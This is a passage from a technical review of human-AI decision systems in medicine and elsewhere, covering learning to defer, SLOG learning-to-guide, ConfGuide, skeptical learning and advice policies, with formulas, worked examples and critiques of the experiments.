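$$L_{OvA} = \phi(s_y) + \sum_{k\neq y}\phi(-s_k) + \begin{cases}\phi(s_\perp) & \text{if the expert was right}\\ \phi(-s_\perp) & \text{if she was wrong}\end{cases}$$

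The first two terms raise the score of the correct label and lower the others. The last term trains the "defer" score to predict whether the expert is right, and $1/(1+e^{-s_\perp})$ converts that score into a probability that always lies between 0 and 1. The system still defers when "defer" has the highest score. This surrogate is also consistent.

On the same images, the average gap between the stated probability and the expert's actual accuracy was 3.01% with the one-vs-all loss and 7.58% with the softmax, even after Verma and Nalisnick capped the softmax's impossible values at 1. They report that the one-vs-all system was about as accurate as the softmax system, and often more accurate, on tasks that include diagnosing skin lesions. One drawback is that the label probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that the method might do worse when data are scarce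 or some classes are much rarer than others, which is common in medicine.

An impossible value may do no harm if a hospital only wants to send each scan to the right place, because a "defer" option with more than half the total has the largest share anyway. Calibration matters when someone wants to subtract a cost from the expert's chance of being right, or to tell a doctor how risky a decision is.

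### Training in stages or all at once

Developers can train the classifier and the deferral policy together, as Mozannar and Sontag do, or in stages. In staged training, they first fit a classifier to the correct labels, ignoring the expert, and then keep it fixed while they train the policy. A common version adds a second model that estimates how likely the expert is to be right. The system hands a case to the expert when that estimate is higher than the classifier's confidence in its own prediction.

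Joint training can help only because real classifiers cannot find the most probable label for every scan. With limited capacity or data, a classifier does better if its training focuses on the scans it will keep. The optimal rule alone gives no reason to prefer joint training, because the best classifier outputs the most probable label for any scan it keeps, and an expert's availability does not change that label.

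Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, put bounds on the difference for tasks with two labels. They measure the richness of a type of model by its VC dimension, $d$, the largest number of cases that the model can label in every possible pattern. Let $\Delta$ be the extra error from staged training in the worst case, for the best choice of model types with given dimensions. Then

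$$\frac{1}{d_{\text{classifier}}+1} \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; \frac{d_{\text{policy}}}{d_{\text{classifier}}}$$

A classifier that uses two measurements and separates cases with a straight line has a VC dimension of 3. For such a classifier, there is some task and some expert on which staged training makes at least 25 more errors per 100 cases. This minimum shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes richer. The upper bound is useful only if the policy is much simpler than the classifier, because the ratio is 1 when both are equally rich, and two error rates can never differ by more than 1. Both bounds describe worst cases, and an ordinary task may show no gap.

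Staged training is sub-optimal for small models in the worst case, but experimental results are more mixed. Punzi and colleagues cite earlier research for the view that it is sub-optimal in the 2024 version of their survey. Mozannar and Sontag compared their joint method with a staged one on CIFAR-10, using simulated experts who were perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. The joint method was about 1 point more accurate on average. With only 2,000 training images, the gap grew to almost 8 points (70.12% vs. 62.33%). They attribute the larger gap to the staged method having to train two networks on the same few images.

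They also used CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays. Their simulated expert was more reliable on scans that showed support devices, on the theory that such patients have a medical history she might know. They scored systems by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation of diseased from healthy scans and 0.5 for guessing. For pleural effusion, the joint method's average lead was 0.014 when the expert was always right on scans with devices and right 70% of the time on the others. The lead was 0.001 when she was right 70% of the time on both, and so had no particular strengths for the system to learn.

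Staged training has an advantage when many cases have a correct label but no expert reading, because it can use all of them to fit the classifier. Charusaie and colleagues prove a better error guarantee for it here, provided the type of classifier the developers chose includes the best possible one. Mozannar and Sontag found a way to use such data in joint training too. They had human labels for 5,000 images but not for another 50,000, so they trained a model to predict where the human would err and used its predictions for the 50,000. Their system reached 96.29% accuracy, against 95.09% for the staged one. However, it deferred 48% of the images, compared with 21% for the staged system, so the extra 1.2 points took more than twice as much human work.

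Practical considerations mostly favour training in stages. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, notes that joint methods need more computation and have to be designed for a particular combination of classifier and rejector, while developers can reuse a staged method with other combinations. Mozannar and Sontag's joint method is an exception on computation, since it adds only a single output to an existing network. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* raises a more serious worry, which is that when the experts are away, a classifier that has specialised in the scans it keeps cannot take over the ones it would normally defer.

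Joint training therefore makes most sense when the expert's accuracy is uneven and either the classifier is small or there is little data. When the classifier is powerful and there are few expert readings, staged training probably performs almost as well and is easier to maintain.

### Several experts, limited time and newcomers

With several radiologists, the system can have one "defer" output for each. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) develops a family of surrogate losses for this setting, with guarantees that apply only to some types of model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the earlier multi-expert losses, like the single-expert losses they extend, lack realizable consistency, and it develops new ones that have it.

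None of these losses limits how many cases an expert receives. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* objects that if one fraud analyst is better than her colleagues at everything, the optimal rule sends her every case. For a single expert, Mozannar and Sontag solve this by ranking the cases by how far the score for "defer" exceeds the best label's score, then sending as many from the top as the expert has time for. In the invented example, the expert is 30 points more accurate than the model on context-dependent scans and 5 points more accurate on ambiguous ones. With time for 200 readings, she would take all 100 context-dependent scans and half the ambiguous ones, and the system would get 919 scans right.

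Choosing cases is harder with a team of experts. The strongest reader should take the cases on which her colleagues are most likely to err, even if she is also the best choice for others, so the system has to assign a whole batch at once. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) cites a 2025 method for controlling how the workload is distributed when some expert labels are missing.

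The system also needs to adapt when a new radiologist arrives, because it has learned her predecessor's strengths instead of hers. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) train a network to turn a few of an expert's past decisions into a numerical summary of her behaviour. A second network uses the summary to predict whether she will be right on a new image. These predictions replace missing expert labels during training. Once the system is in use, the summary lets it adjust to an expert who wasn't in its training data. Ramgolam and colleagues report accuracy close to that of a system trained on every expert's full set of labels.

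They tested the method on small photographs and on images of clothing and traffic signs, with ten simulated experts. On the ten-class tasks, each expert was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two. One example from each class is enough to show which classes such an expert gets right, and the smallest set they used had two per class. It would take far more examples to learn when a radiologist is right if their accuracy varies with image quality, the patient's build and the condition itself.

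### A fixed expert

Madras and colleagues describe the decision-maker in their framework as a "fixed, unknown black-box". The system may learn how she behaves, but the framework assumes that her behaviour stays the same. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* questions this assumption, because people learn and change their minds, and the cases change as well. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* addresses changing cases by proposing to detect those unlike the training data and send them to a person, on the grounds that people often adapt better to new situations and that the policy's own estimates are least reliable there.

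A less obvious assumption is that the expert's accuracy on a scan does not depend on which other scans she reads. The radiologist in the invented example was right on 80% of ambiguous scans and 85% of context-dependent ones when she read all 1,000. Under deferral she reads only the 300 scans in those two groups, all of them difficult. She might concentrate better with fewer scans to read, but she might also tire or lose her sense of what a normal scan looks like.

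In the example, if her accuracy on both groups fell by 7 points, the system would get 21 fewer scans right, for a total of 903. That is the same total she achieved alone, although she would still be reading 700 fewer scans. A fall of just over 13 points would reduce the total to 884, the same as the model without a radiologist. Training data from an expert who read every scan cannot show whether such falls occur, so experiments with people are needed to find out.

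## How does a learning-to-guide system train a model to advise without deciding?

Learning to guide trains a model to write text that helps a radiologist decide, to try to raise her accuracy on every scan. A deferral system instead treats her accuracy as fixed and sends her the scans where her judgment helps most. Debodeep Banerjee, Stefano Teso and Andrea Passerini introduced learning to guide in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, along with a training method called SLOG (Surrogate-based Learning to Guide). Banerjee and colleagues revised the method in a longer paper a year later and tested it on chest X-rays.

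### Two complaints and three aims

The proposal starts from the two complaints described earlier, that deferral leads people to rely too much on the machine's decisions and gives them no help with deferred scans. Both are partly claims about how people behave, and the two papers cite research on anchoring but don't test either complaint.

One of the 2023 paper's two versions says that learning to guide "avoids these issues entirely", while the other, the workshop version, says that it is "aimed at mitigating these issues". The second claim is easier to defend because guidance is also machine output.

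Banerjee and colleagues set three aims for a team: complementarity, which concerns decisions on average; synergy, which concerns individual decisions; and reliability, which requires the team's decisions to be more reliable than either member's. Complementarity and synergy also take savings in mental effort into account. They accept that deferral can achieve complementarity but argue that it ignores synergy. Strict deferral necessarily does so because only one member contributes to each decision.

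They then require guidance to be *interpretable*, so that the expert can understand it, and *informative* about the decision she has to make. "Haze at the left base" meets both requirements. "The feeding tube is in its usual place" is interpretable but gives her little information about an effusion. The numbers inside a neural network might contain everything needed to detect one, but she could not read them.

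According to Banerjee and colleagues, guidance with these two properties encourages all three aims. The argument is weakest on reliability. They say that interpretable guidance lets the expert judge its quality, but an expert could easily understand a false sentence and still be misled by it. One of their own examples, written by a model trained with SLOG, describes a scan as "compared to previous exam" and says that effusions are "again seen". The model's only input was the current scan, so it had no earlier exam to compare. It had picked up the phrases from radiologists' reports.

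### Rating the expert's decisions

A vision-language model takes an image and produces text about it. These models can already write radiology reports, and a perfectly accurate report would be ideal guidance, but training a model to that standard requires huge amounts of data. SLOG requires less data because it aims only to make the text accurate about the features that matter for the decision, even if it overlooks less important details.

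The obstacle resembles the one that led developers of deferral systems to use surrogate losses: nobody can calculate how a slight change to the text would alter a radiologist's decision. She also cannot read the many thousands of texts that a model generates during training. SLOG therefore uses a *quality model*, which predicts how good her decision will be after she reads a given piece of guidance. The procedure has five steps:

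1. A pre-trained vision-language model writes guidance for a small set of scans. For each text it also produces an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the model.
2. An expert reads each text alongside its scan and decides which conditions are present.
3. Someone rates each of her decisions from 0 to 1, by comparing it with the known answer or by asking a second expert.
4. The quality model learns to predict these ratings from the scan and the embedding.
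5. Developers freeze the quality model and fine-tune the vision-language model to produce guidance with high predicted ratings. They can then repeat the last step on new batches of scans.

The rating in step 3 is the main change from the 2023 version, in which the expert scored the guidance for how useful it was in reaching a decision. A radiologist may give a high score to a clear, confident paragraph that leads her to the wrong answer. Rating the decision instead reveals this kind of error, but someone has to know the right answer or find a second expert.

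Write $x_i$ for scan $i$, $e_i$ for the embedding of its guidance, and $q_{ij}$ for the rating of the expert's decision about condition $j$. If $Q_j(x_i, e_i)$ is the quality model's prediction of that rating, then training on $n$ rated scans with $m$ conditions minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{CE}\big(q_{ij},\,Q_j(x_i,e_i)\big)$$

where $\text{CE}(q,p) = -q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$ is the cross-entropy loss. If the expert got a decision right, so that $q=1$, a prediction of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the loss, while a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30. The quality model in the 2023 version received the embedding but not the scan. With both, it can in principle detect text that does not fit the image.

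### Fine-tuning the text generator

With $g$ for the vision-language model, SLOG fine-tunes it by minimising

$$L_{\text{text}}(g)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}Q_j(x_i,e_i)$$

The first term is the usual loss for training a text generator. It is small when the model gives a high probability to the words radiologists wrote about the training scans. The second term is the average predicted rating over a larger set of $N$ scans, which don't need written reports or ratings. The minus sign means a higher predicted rating lowers the loss, and $\lambda$ sets how much the ratings count. The 2023 loss has the same form.

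Each term guards against a different failure. Without the first, the model could lose its ability to write a report, or drift towards text that scores well but has nothing to do with the scan. Such drift is a real risk because the quality model learns from few examples and will score some text wrongly. Without the second term, the model would learn only to imitate radiologists' reports, and would give a sentence about the position of a tube as much weight as one about the haze.

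Suppose, as an invented example, that the model could describe the hazy scan in two ways. The first description uses typical wording but leaves out the haze, so its text loss is 1.0 and its predicted rating is 0.6. The second mentions the haze in less typical words, so its text loss is 1.2 and its predicted rating is 0.8. If $\lambda=0$, only the text loss counts, so training favors the first description. If $\lambda=10$, the value Banerjee and colleagues used, the totals are $1.0-6=-5.0$ and $1.2-8=-6.8$, so training favors the second, which has the lower total. The two descriptions tie at $\lambda=1$.

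The quality model scores the embedding because training can then calculate which small changes would raise the score. This calculation wouldn't work on the finished words, because the text generator chooses them in discrete steps. But the predicted rating can rise without an equal improvement in the words the radiologist reads. Fine-tuning also changes the embeddings, so a quality model trained on the old ones may become less accurate. The 2023 version therefore refits the quality model in every round, which takes very little computation compared with fine-tuning the text generator. In the 2024 experiment, the developers fitted it only once, at the start.

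The method optimises whatever the ratings measure. Banerjee and colleagues warn that someone could use it to steer experts towards a third party's undisclosed goals. For example, a company that paid for treatment could rate decisions by how little they cost. The radiologist would still make every decision, but the guidance she read would be designed to push her towards cheap ones. Banerjee and colleagues rely on interpretable guidance and expert knowledge to prevent this, though these safeguards would do little against guidance that is true but selective.

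### Comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback

Banerjee and colleagues call SLOG a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of making language models more useful. In that method, people judge a model's responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns by trial and error to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. SLOG's quality model serves as the reward model.

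They point to two differences between SLOG and reinforcement learning from human feedback. SLOG replaces trial and error with the direct adjustments described above, which is more efficient. It also tries to improve one person's decisions on one task, while reinforcement learning from human feedback usually aims at general qualities such as factual accuracy and fairness. For example, an accurate paragraph about the heart might please readers but not help a radiologist looking for fluid around the lung.

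Another related approach is *explain-then-predict*, in which a model writes an explanation and then derives its own prediction from it. In learning to guide, a person takes that last step. Explain-then-predict also requires examples of good explanations, which are scarce, whereas SLOG requires only ratings.

### The chest X-ray experiments

Both papers used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,100 chest X-ray images and 227,827 radiology reports. The 2023 experiment tested only whether a quality model can predict ratings, and the developers computed those ratings from the radiologists' reports instead of collecting them from experts. They added 1 for each condition reported as present, subtracted 1 for each reported as absent, and counted unclear or missing mentions as 0. This is an odd measure of usefulness, because a report that rules out an effusion scores lower than one that never mentions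 effusions.

The quality model's typical error (root-mean-square) was 0.1828 on 1,627 test cases. *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* describes this as "well within the variance" of the scores, given as 0.1817. If that figure is a true variance, always guessing the average score would give an error of about 0.43, so the model had learned a lot. But if it is a standard deviation, the model had learned nothing, because guessing the average would give an error of about 0.18. The workshop version used almost twice as much data and leaves the same doubt, with an error of 0.1744 against 0.1701.

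The 2024 experiment tested the whole method. The text generator was R2Gen, a 2020 model that writes the findings section of a report. The task was to diagnose each of 14 conditions, including "no finding", as present, absent or unclear. A neural network simulated the expert. It was trained on labels that an automatic tool extracted from the impression section of real reports, and the developers used labels for only 10% of the training data.

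The researchers first trained the simulated expert to predict the 14 labels from radiologists' findings. They then gave it real and generated findings from cases outside its training set and recorded which labels it got right. These results served as the ratings for the quality model. Finally, they fine-tuned R2Gen for ten passes through the training data.

The simulated expert's diagnoses on new scans were scored for precision, recall and F1, all given as percentages. *Precision* is the share of reported conditions that are present, and *recall* is the share of present conditions that the expert reports. *F1* combines the two and is high only when both are high. *Micro* scores pool all the diagnoses, so common conditions count for more. *Macro* scores average over the 14 conditions, giving each equal weight.

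| Score | R2Gen, pre-trained | R2Gen, ordinary fine-tuning ($\lambda=0$) | R2Gen with SLOG ($\lambda=10$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro precision | 25.56 | 25.74 | 25.78 |
| Micro recall | 25.77 | 26.57 | 29.13 |
| Micro F1 | 25.35 | 26.19 | 27.35 |
| Macro F1 | 14.25 (printed as 15.70) | 15.02 | 16.47 |
| F1 for pleural effusion | 37.96 | 41.12 | 40.18 |

The paper gives the pre-trained model's macro F1 as 15.70, but the 14 individual F1 scores average 14.25. The printed row appears to have precision and F1 swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning actually raised the score, but the printed figure makes it look harmful.

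The middle column is the fairest comparison for SLOG because that model had the same amount of extra training, but without the ratings. SLOG scored 1.16 points higher in micro F1 and 1.45 points higher in macro F1. Nearly all of the micro F1 gain came from recall, so the simulated expert found more of the conditions, while false alarms did not become a larger share of its findings. The guidance also stayed about as close to radiologists' wording as before, according to BLEU, a standard measure of text overlap.

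Banerjee and colleagues report that SLOG did better on nine conditions and worse on two. For the other three (pneumonia, fracture and a category of other pleural problems), no system made a correct positive diagnosis. The nine-to-two count is correct only for the comparison with the pre-trained model. Against ordinary fine-tuning, SLOG did better on eight conditions and worse on three, including pleural effusion. The table gives no margins of error, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

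All the scores are also very low in absolute terms. With SLOG's guidance, the simulated expert found only 36% of the effusions. R2Gen is an old model, so these scores indicate little about current ones. General-purpose models were not an easy replacement at first. In *GPT-4V Cannot Generate Radiology Reports Yet*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and an earlier GPT-4 model with vision on MIMIC-CXR and two other collections. Both models, which are now also out of date, wrote very poor reports.

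### A neural network in place of the radiologist

Simulating the expert makes the experiment easy to run and repeat, but it leaves out the human decision-maker the proposal is about. A neural network doesn't get tired, anchor on a first impression or lose confidence in its own judgement. If guidance causes automation bias in radiologists, this experiment could not have detected it. It also could not have shown whether guidance reduces mental effort, which is part of two of the three aims.

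The same network also produced the training ratings and served as the reader in the final test. SLOG therefore tuned its guidance to the same reader it was tested on. The result supports the claim that a quality model can learn what helps a given reader. It is weaker evidence that the text would help anyone else, because a phrase that reliably triggers the right label in a network may mean little to a doctor.

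The comparison covers three ways of producing guidance but no deferral system, although the developers could have built one around the same simulated expert. The results table also has no score for the simulated expert working from the scan alone or for a classifier working alone. Complementarity requires the team to beat both, so the table cannot establish it. A March 2026 revision adds other report generators, including R2GenCMN, and a test with a human physician, who had no part in the scores above.

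### When guidance contains the answer

SLOG's loss does not prevent the model from stating a diagnosis. In one example that Banerjee and colleagues present as a success, the text after SLOG training includes the sentence "Patchy opacities in the lung bases likely reflect areas of atelectasis." Atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, is one of the 14 conditions the expert has to diagnose, so the sentence is a recommendation on that diagnosis. The text also states that there is no pleural effusion and no pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), which are two more of the 14 conditions.

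The untrained R2Gen text had the same problem, because radiologists' findings sections often name conditions or rule them out. But SLOG probably makes it worse. Its quality term rewards text that leads the reader to the right label, and stating the label is the surest way to do that if the reader believes the text. The paper notes with approval that SLOG's text recovers content from the impression section, although the text generator never trained on impressions.

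In the extreme case, the expert always follows the guidance, so $h(x,g(x))$ equals the label it implies, and the model in effect decides every case while she remains responsible. Requiring the guidance to be informative therefore conflicts with the aim of leaving the decision open. Developers could remove any sentence that names a condition under review, but that would also remove information she might want. They could also penalize the model for stating conclusions. Either change would make the system fit its description better, but would probably lower its measured accuracy.

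### Guidance from prompts

Two later systems from the same group keep the name "guidance" but drop both the ratings and the fine-tuning. They prompt an existing model instead, which takes far fewer resources. However, they no longer learn from an expert's decisions, so whoever writes the prompt determines what counts as good guidance.

*MedGellan* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to help predict patients' diagnoses at hospital discharge. The model first reads the triage note, written when the patient arrives at the emergency department. It then reads the chest X-ray report, revises its assessment and writes a summary. The model is instructed not to give final diagnoses but to use phrases such as "high likelihood of X", so its guidance also comes close to a recommendation.

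The physician in MedGellan sees only the summary, so the decision is $h(g(x))$ instead of $h(x,g(x))$. This saves time, but the physician cannot check the summary against the records, which removes the safeguard that interpretability was supposed to provide.

Language models again played the physician, this time on 1,366 hospital admissions. Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, achieved the best F1 score for broad groups of diagnoses when it was used as both assistant and physician. Its micro F1 was 0.50 with guidance and 0.39 with the two original documents. Recall rose from 0.27 to 0.40, while precision fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Since the same model filled both roles, the guidance couldn't draw on any extra knowledge. The gain may have come from working through the evidence in writing before answering, which might not help a doctor who already does this in her head.

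For three of the four models tested, adding the X-ray report to the triage note without any guidance lowered the F1 score. A doctor would normally expect to do better with the report, so this result also makes the simulated physicians look unlike real ones.

The other system is ConfGuide, from *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance*. Guidance about every possible condition is long and hard to digest, so ConfGuide first narrows the list. A classifier scores 14 conditions on a chest X-ray, and the system keeps those that score above a threshold $t$. A vision-language model, MedGemma 27B, then generates arguments for and against each one, a format meant to reduce anchoring. For an enlarged heart, the argument for might be that the heart's outline looks wide, and the argument against might be that X-rays taken from the front magnify the heart.

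The threshold comes from *conformal risk control*, a method that limits how often a system makes a chosen kind of error. Here the error is leaving out a condition that is present. If a scan shows two conditions and the system keeps one, the miss rate $M_i(t)$ for that scan is 0.5. With $n$ scans set aside for calibration and a target rate $\epsilon$, the method chooses the highest threshold for which

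$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_i(t)+1}{n+1}\le\epsilon$$

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst possible result on the next scan. If new scans resemble the calibration scans, the average miss rate on them stays at or below $\epsilon$.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the target miss rate, which the developers set at 0.45 because the miss rate changed least around that value. On 500 test scans, the average miss rate was 43%. A target of 0.10 would have kept nearly 12 of the 14 conditions on each scan, too many for a short list, while 0.45 kept about 7.

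This choice means that the doctor cannot review conditions the system has left out. The test scans had 1,392 positive labels, and the filter removed about 487 of them. Nearly half of the removed labels were for medical devices visible in the scan, and the filter removed only 8 of the 104 effusion labels. Even so, the model alone decides that the conditions it leaves out are absent, so ConfGuide separates responsibilities there in much the same way that its developers criticise in deferral systems.

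They tested it with two vision-language models as doctors. The micro F1 scores show how much each stage contributed:

| Stage | GPT-4o mini as doctor | Qwen3-VL 8B as doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 36.05 | 36.05 |
| Doctor reviews the kept conditions using the scan | 47.07 | 42.34 |
| Doctor also reads the arguments | 50.76 | 48.94 |

With GPT-4o mini, three-quarters of the improvement came from having a second model look at the scan, and the arguments added 3.69 points. With Qwen3-VL, the arguments added 6.60 points, about half of the improvement. This experiment provides better evidence than the SLOG experiment because it tests the same simulated doctor with and without guidance.

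The effect varied a lot between medical conditions. The filter kept 96 true effusions. GPT-4o mini accepted 83 of them from the scan alone and all 96 after reading the arguments, although it also accepted 99 of the 103 false alarms. For edema, or fluid in the lungs, it accepted all 63 true cases without the arguments and only 31 with them. Arguments against a diagnosis can evidently lead a reader to reject a correct one. Both simulated doctors also rejected every true pneumothorax after reading the arguments. The test set had only nine, but the condition can be an emergency.

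Two clinicians also tested ConfGuide in a small study, making 15 decisions each. The guidance helped them identify some conditions but did not help with a minority of others. The paper gives no scores for this study and says that reliable conclusions will need a much larger one.

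## What other kinds of help leave the expert deciding every case?

Guidance in the strict sense never states the model's answer. Several other designs also have the expert decide every case, but show her the whole answer on some cases, part of it, or evidence from which she could work it out. The table orders these designs roughly by how much of the answer she sees, starting with the most, and shows when she sees it. An ordinary recommendation would come first, because it gives her the model's label on every case before she answers.

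| Design | What the expert sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical learning | The model's label | After her own answer, if the system has grounds to question it |
| Selective advice | The model's prediction | After her own answer, if a policy expects the prediction to help |
| Personalised support | Nothing, the model's label or other people's labels | Before she answers |
| Prediction sets | A shortlist of labels | Before she answers |
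| Evaluative AI | Evidence for and against possible answers | While she weighs them |
| Guidance | A description of the case | Before she answers |

### Objecting after the expert has answered

Zeni and colleagues proposed skeptical learning in 2019. The expert answers first, and the system questions her answer only when the model has been accurate enough in the past to justify doing so. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021) describes the method as designed mainly for personal assistants that learn from unreliable users. For example, an assistant that asks its owner what she is doing will get some careless replies.

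The model labels each case independently of the expert. If the two labels agree, hers stands. If they differ, the system computes a score, which Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia (2025), in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making*, give as

$$s(x) = p(f(x)\mid x)\,a_f \;-\; p(h(x)\mid x)\,a_h$$

Here $p(k \mid x)$ is the model's probability for label $k$. The model's past accuracy, $a_f$, is the share of its earlier predictions of the same label that became the final decision, and $a_h$ is the corresponding share of the expert's earlier predictions of her label. If the score exceeds a preset threshold, the system shows her the model's label, and she can switch to it or keep her own. The model then trains on her final label.

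Suppose a radiologist has to say whether an effusion is present, absent or unclear, and she answers "absent". The model gives "present" a probability of 0.80 and "absent" 0.15. In the past, 90% of the model's "present" labels and 80% of her "absent" labels became final. The score is

$$0.80 \times 0.90 - 0.15 \times 0.80 = 0.72 - 0.12 = 0.60$$

With a threshold of 0.50, the system prompts her to reconsider. If only 60% of the model's "present" labels had proved correct, the score would be 0.36 and the system would not prompt her. Zeni and colleagues start the expert's past accuracy at 1 and the model's at 0, so a new model cannot trigger a prompt.

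Her own record can have little effect on the score, because the formula multiplies it by the model's probability for her label. In the example, a perfect record would lower the score only from 0.60 to 0.57. An over-confident model may therefore keep challenging an excellent expert. *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* (2020) addresses this problem with a Gaussian process, a model that is less certain about cases unlike its training examples. *Help the machine to help you* (2025), a user study outside the laboratory, also compares the model's uncertainty about the two labels instead of relying on track records.

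The two accuracies also measure agreement with the final decision, which may be wrong. If the expert refuses every objection, her measured accuracy stays perfect while the model's falls, so objections become rarer even if she was wrong. A radiologist who consistently misses faint effusions would train the model to miss them too. The method is therefore better at catching lapses than at correcting habitual mistakes. In BRIDGET, Mazzoni and colleagues use the same formula while the human is in command, but give older decisions less weight.

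FRANK, the system in the 2025 paper, adds explanations to the objections. The expert can ask for the rule behind the model's label or for similar cases that the model labels the same way or differently. FRANK also checks decisions for fairness and applies rules written by a supervisor. The expert can veto an objection but not a supervisor's rule, so she no longer decides the cases that the rules cover.

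Mazzoni and colleagues tested FRANK on simulated users, with 2,000 records from each of three datasets. Some users accepted or refused objections at random. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, ordinary skeptical learning lowered the accuracy of a user whose own decisions were always right from 100% to 80%. On a dataset about promotions, it raised the accuracy of a user who decided by tossing a coin from 50% to 70%, while FRANK raised it to 82%.

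The explanations were persuasive, but they did not make decisions more accurate. One simulated user on COMPAS accepted 94% of objections after checking FRANK's explanations, compared with 50% when it chose at random. Its accuracy fell from 60% to 53%, though its decisions treated men and women more equally. Mazzoni and colleagues take the high acceptance rate as a sign that the explanations were satisfying, but in a clinic it could equally be a warning that explanations are persuading experts to accept objections they should reject.

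### Learning when to advise

Skeptical learning uses one expert's record to help assess each objection, whereas Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, train a policy on other people's past mistakes. The task, taken from American courts, is to estimate how likely a defendant is to break the terms of pretrial release. The person makes an estimate first, and the policy predicts whether that estimate or an algorithm's is closer to the truth. The person sees the algorithm's estimate, and may revise her own, only if the policy predicts that the algorithm's is closer.

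Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 predictions by 250 people, then ran an experiment in which 1,096 online workers each assessed 50 defendants. The score in the table is one minus the squared error, averaged over predictions. The last column shows how often people switched to the algorithm's exact estimate when they saw it and it differed from their own.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Adopted exactly |
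|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| On randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When the policy expected it to help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Whenever it was in fact closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72.3% |

People predicted better with the learned policy, which gave advice on 37% of cases, than with constant advice. The last row shows how much better a perfect policy would do, though no real system could match it because it requires knowing the outcome in advance. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, slightly above the people advised by the learned policy. Those people did slightly better than the algorithm when Noti and Chen measured plain error instead of squared error, so the evidence for complementarity depends on the measure.

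Part of the difference in adoption is expected, because people who always saw the algorithm's estimate also saw it when their own was better. But among people who received advice at random, those who received less of it followed it more closely (the correlation between amount of advice and exact adoption was −0.23). Noti and Chen call this the *scarcity effect*.

Constant advice also changed the initial estimates people made in each case before seeing the advice. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting zero themselves. Yet people's zero estimates had been more accurate than their estimates on average. Under the learned policy, 11.0% of initial estimates were zero, close to the 10.5% among people who had no advice.

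Noti and Chen also counted errors, treating any estimate above 30% as "high risk". People misclassified fewer safe defendants under the learned policy than when they received advice in every case (22.9% against 38.0%). However, they misclassified more of the defendants who went on to break the terms of their release (51.4% against 41.8%), so a court might not consider the policy an improvement. The participants were online workers, and judges may respond differently.

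*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) adds another condition for giving advice. Its system, TeamRules, estimates how likely the person is to accept a recommendation and withholds it if the chance is below 50%. This spares people from considering advice they would probably reject, but it also leaves them without advice when they are wrong and unlikely to change their minds.

### Choosing the form of help

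A policy can also choose what kind of help to give. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built Modiste, a tool that learns which form of support suits which person on which cases. Write $A$ for a form of support and $r_A(x)$ for a person's chance of error on case $x$ when she has it. The best choice is

$$\pi^*(x) = \arg\min_A\, r_A(x)$$

Modiste starts with no information about the person and sets every $r_A(x)$ to 0.5. After each decision, it records the case, the support and whether she was right. One version estimates her error on a new case by averaging the results of the most similar earlier cases. It mostly picks the support with the lowest estimate, but it also tries forms of support it has seldom used, because a few unlucky early results could otherwise rule out a useful one.

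Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste with 80 people. Thirty of them classified 100 animal photographs, either alone, with a model's label or with a summary of other people's labels. The researchers deliberately corrupted different classes of image for the person, the model and the other labellers, so each option was less useful for some classes than for others. The nearest-neighbour version of Modiste led to fewer errors than any fixed form of support or a policy based on what suited most people.

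The other 50 participants answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and foreign policy, with or without answers from a language model. Here Modiste did no better on average than always showing the model's answers, because most participants benefited from them on almost everything. The language model, a version of GPT-3.5, is now old, and hiding a stronger model's answers would probably help even less. The photograph result shows that personalisation can work when people's needs differ, but the researchers designed that task to create such differences.

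Modiste also needs quick feedback on whether each decision was right. A radiologist may wait weeks for a diagnosis to be confirmed, or never find out. Where feedback is available, Modiste could offer guidance as one of its options, so that one radiologist gets a description of a scan and another gets a label.

Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations*, personalise explanations in a similar way. Their algorithm, Ardent, learns which explanations help each person. It improved results in simulations and in a user study on classifying images. The human still makes the final decision, but unlike guidance, the explanations support an answer that the model already has.

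### Narrowing the options

A *prediction set* is a shortlist of labels that contains the right one a chosen percentage of the time. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed requiring experts to choose from such a set, so that they don't have to judge when to trust the model. That paper's evidence came from simulations. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) followed up with a large experiment on people.

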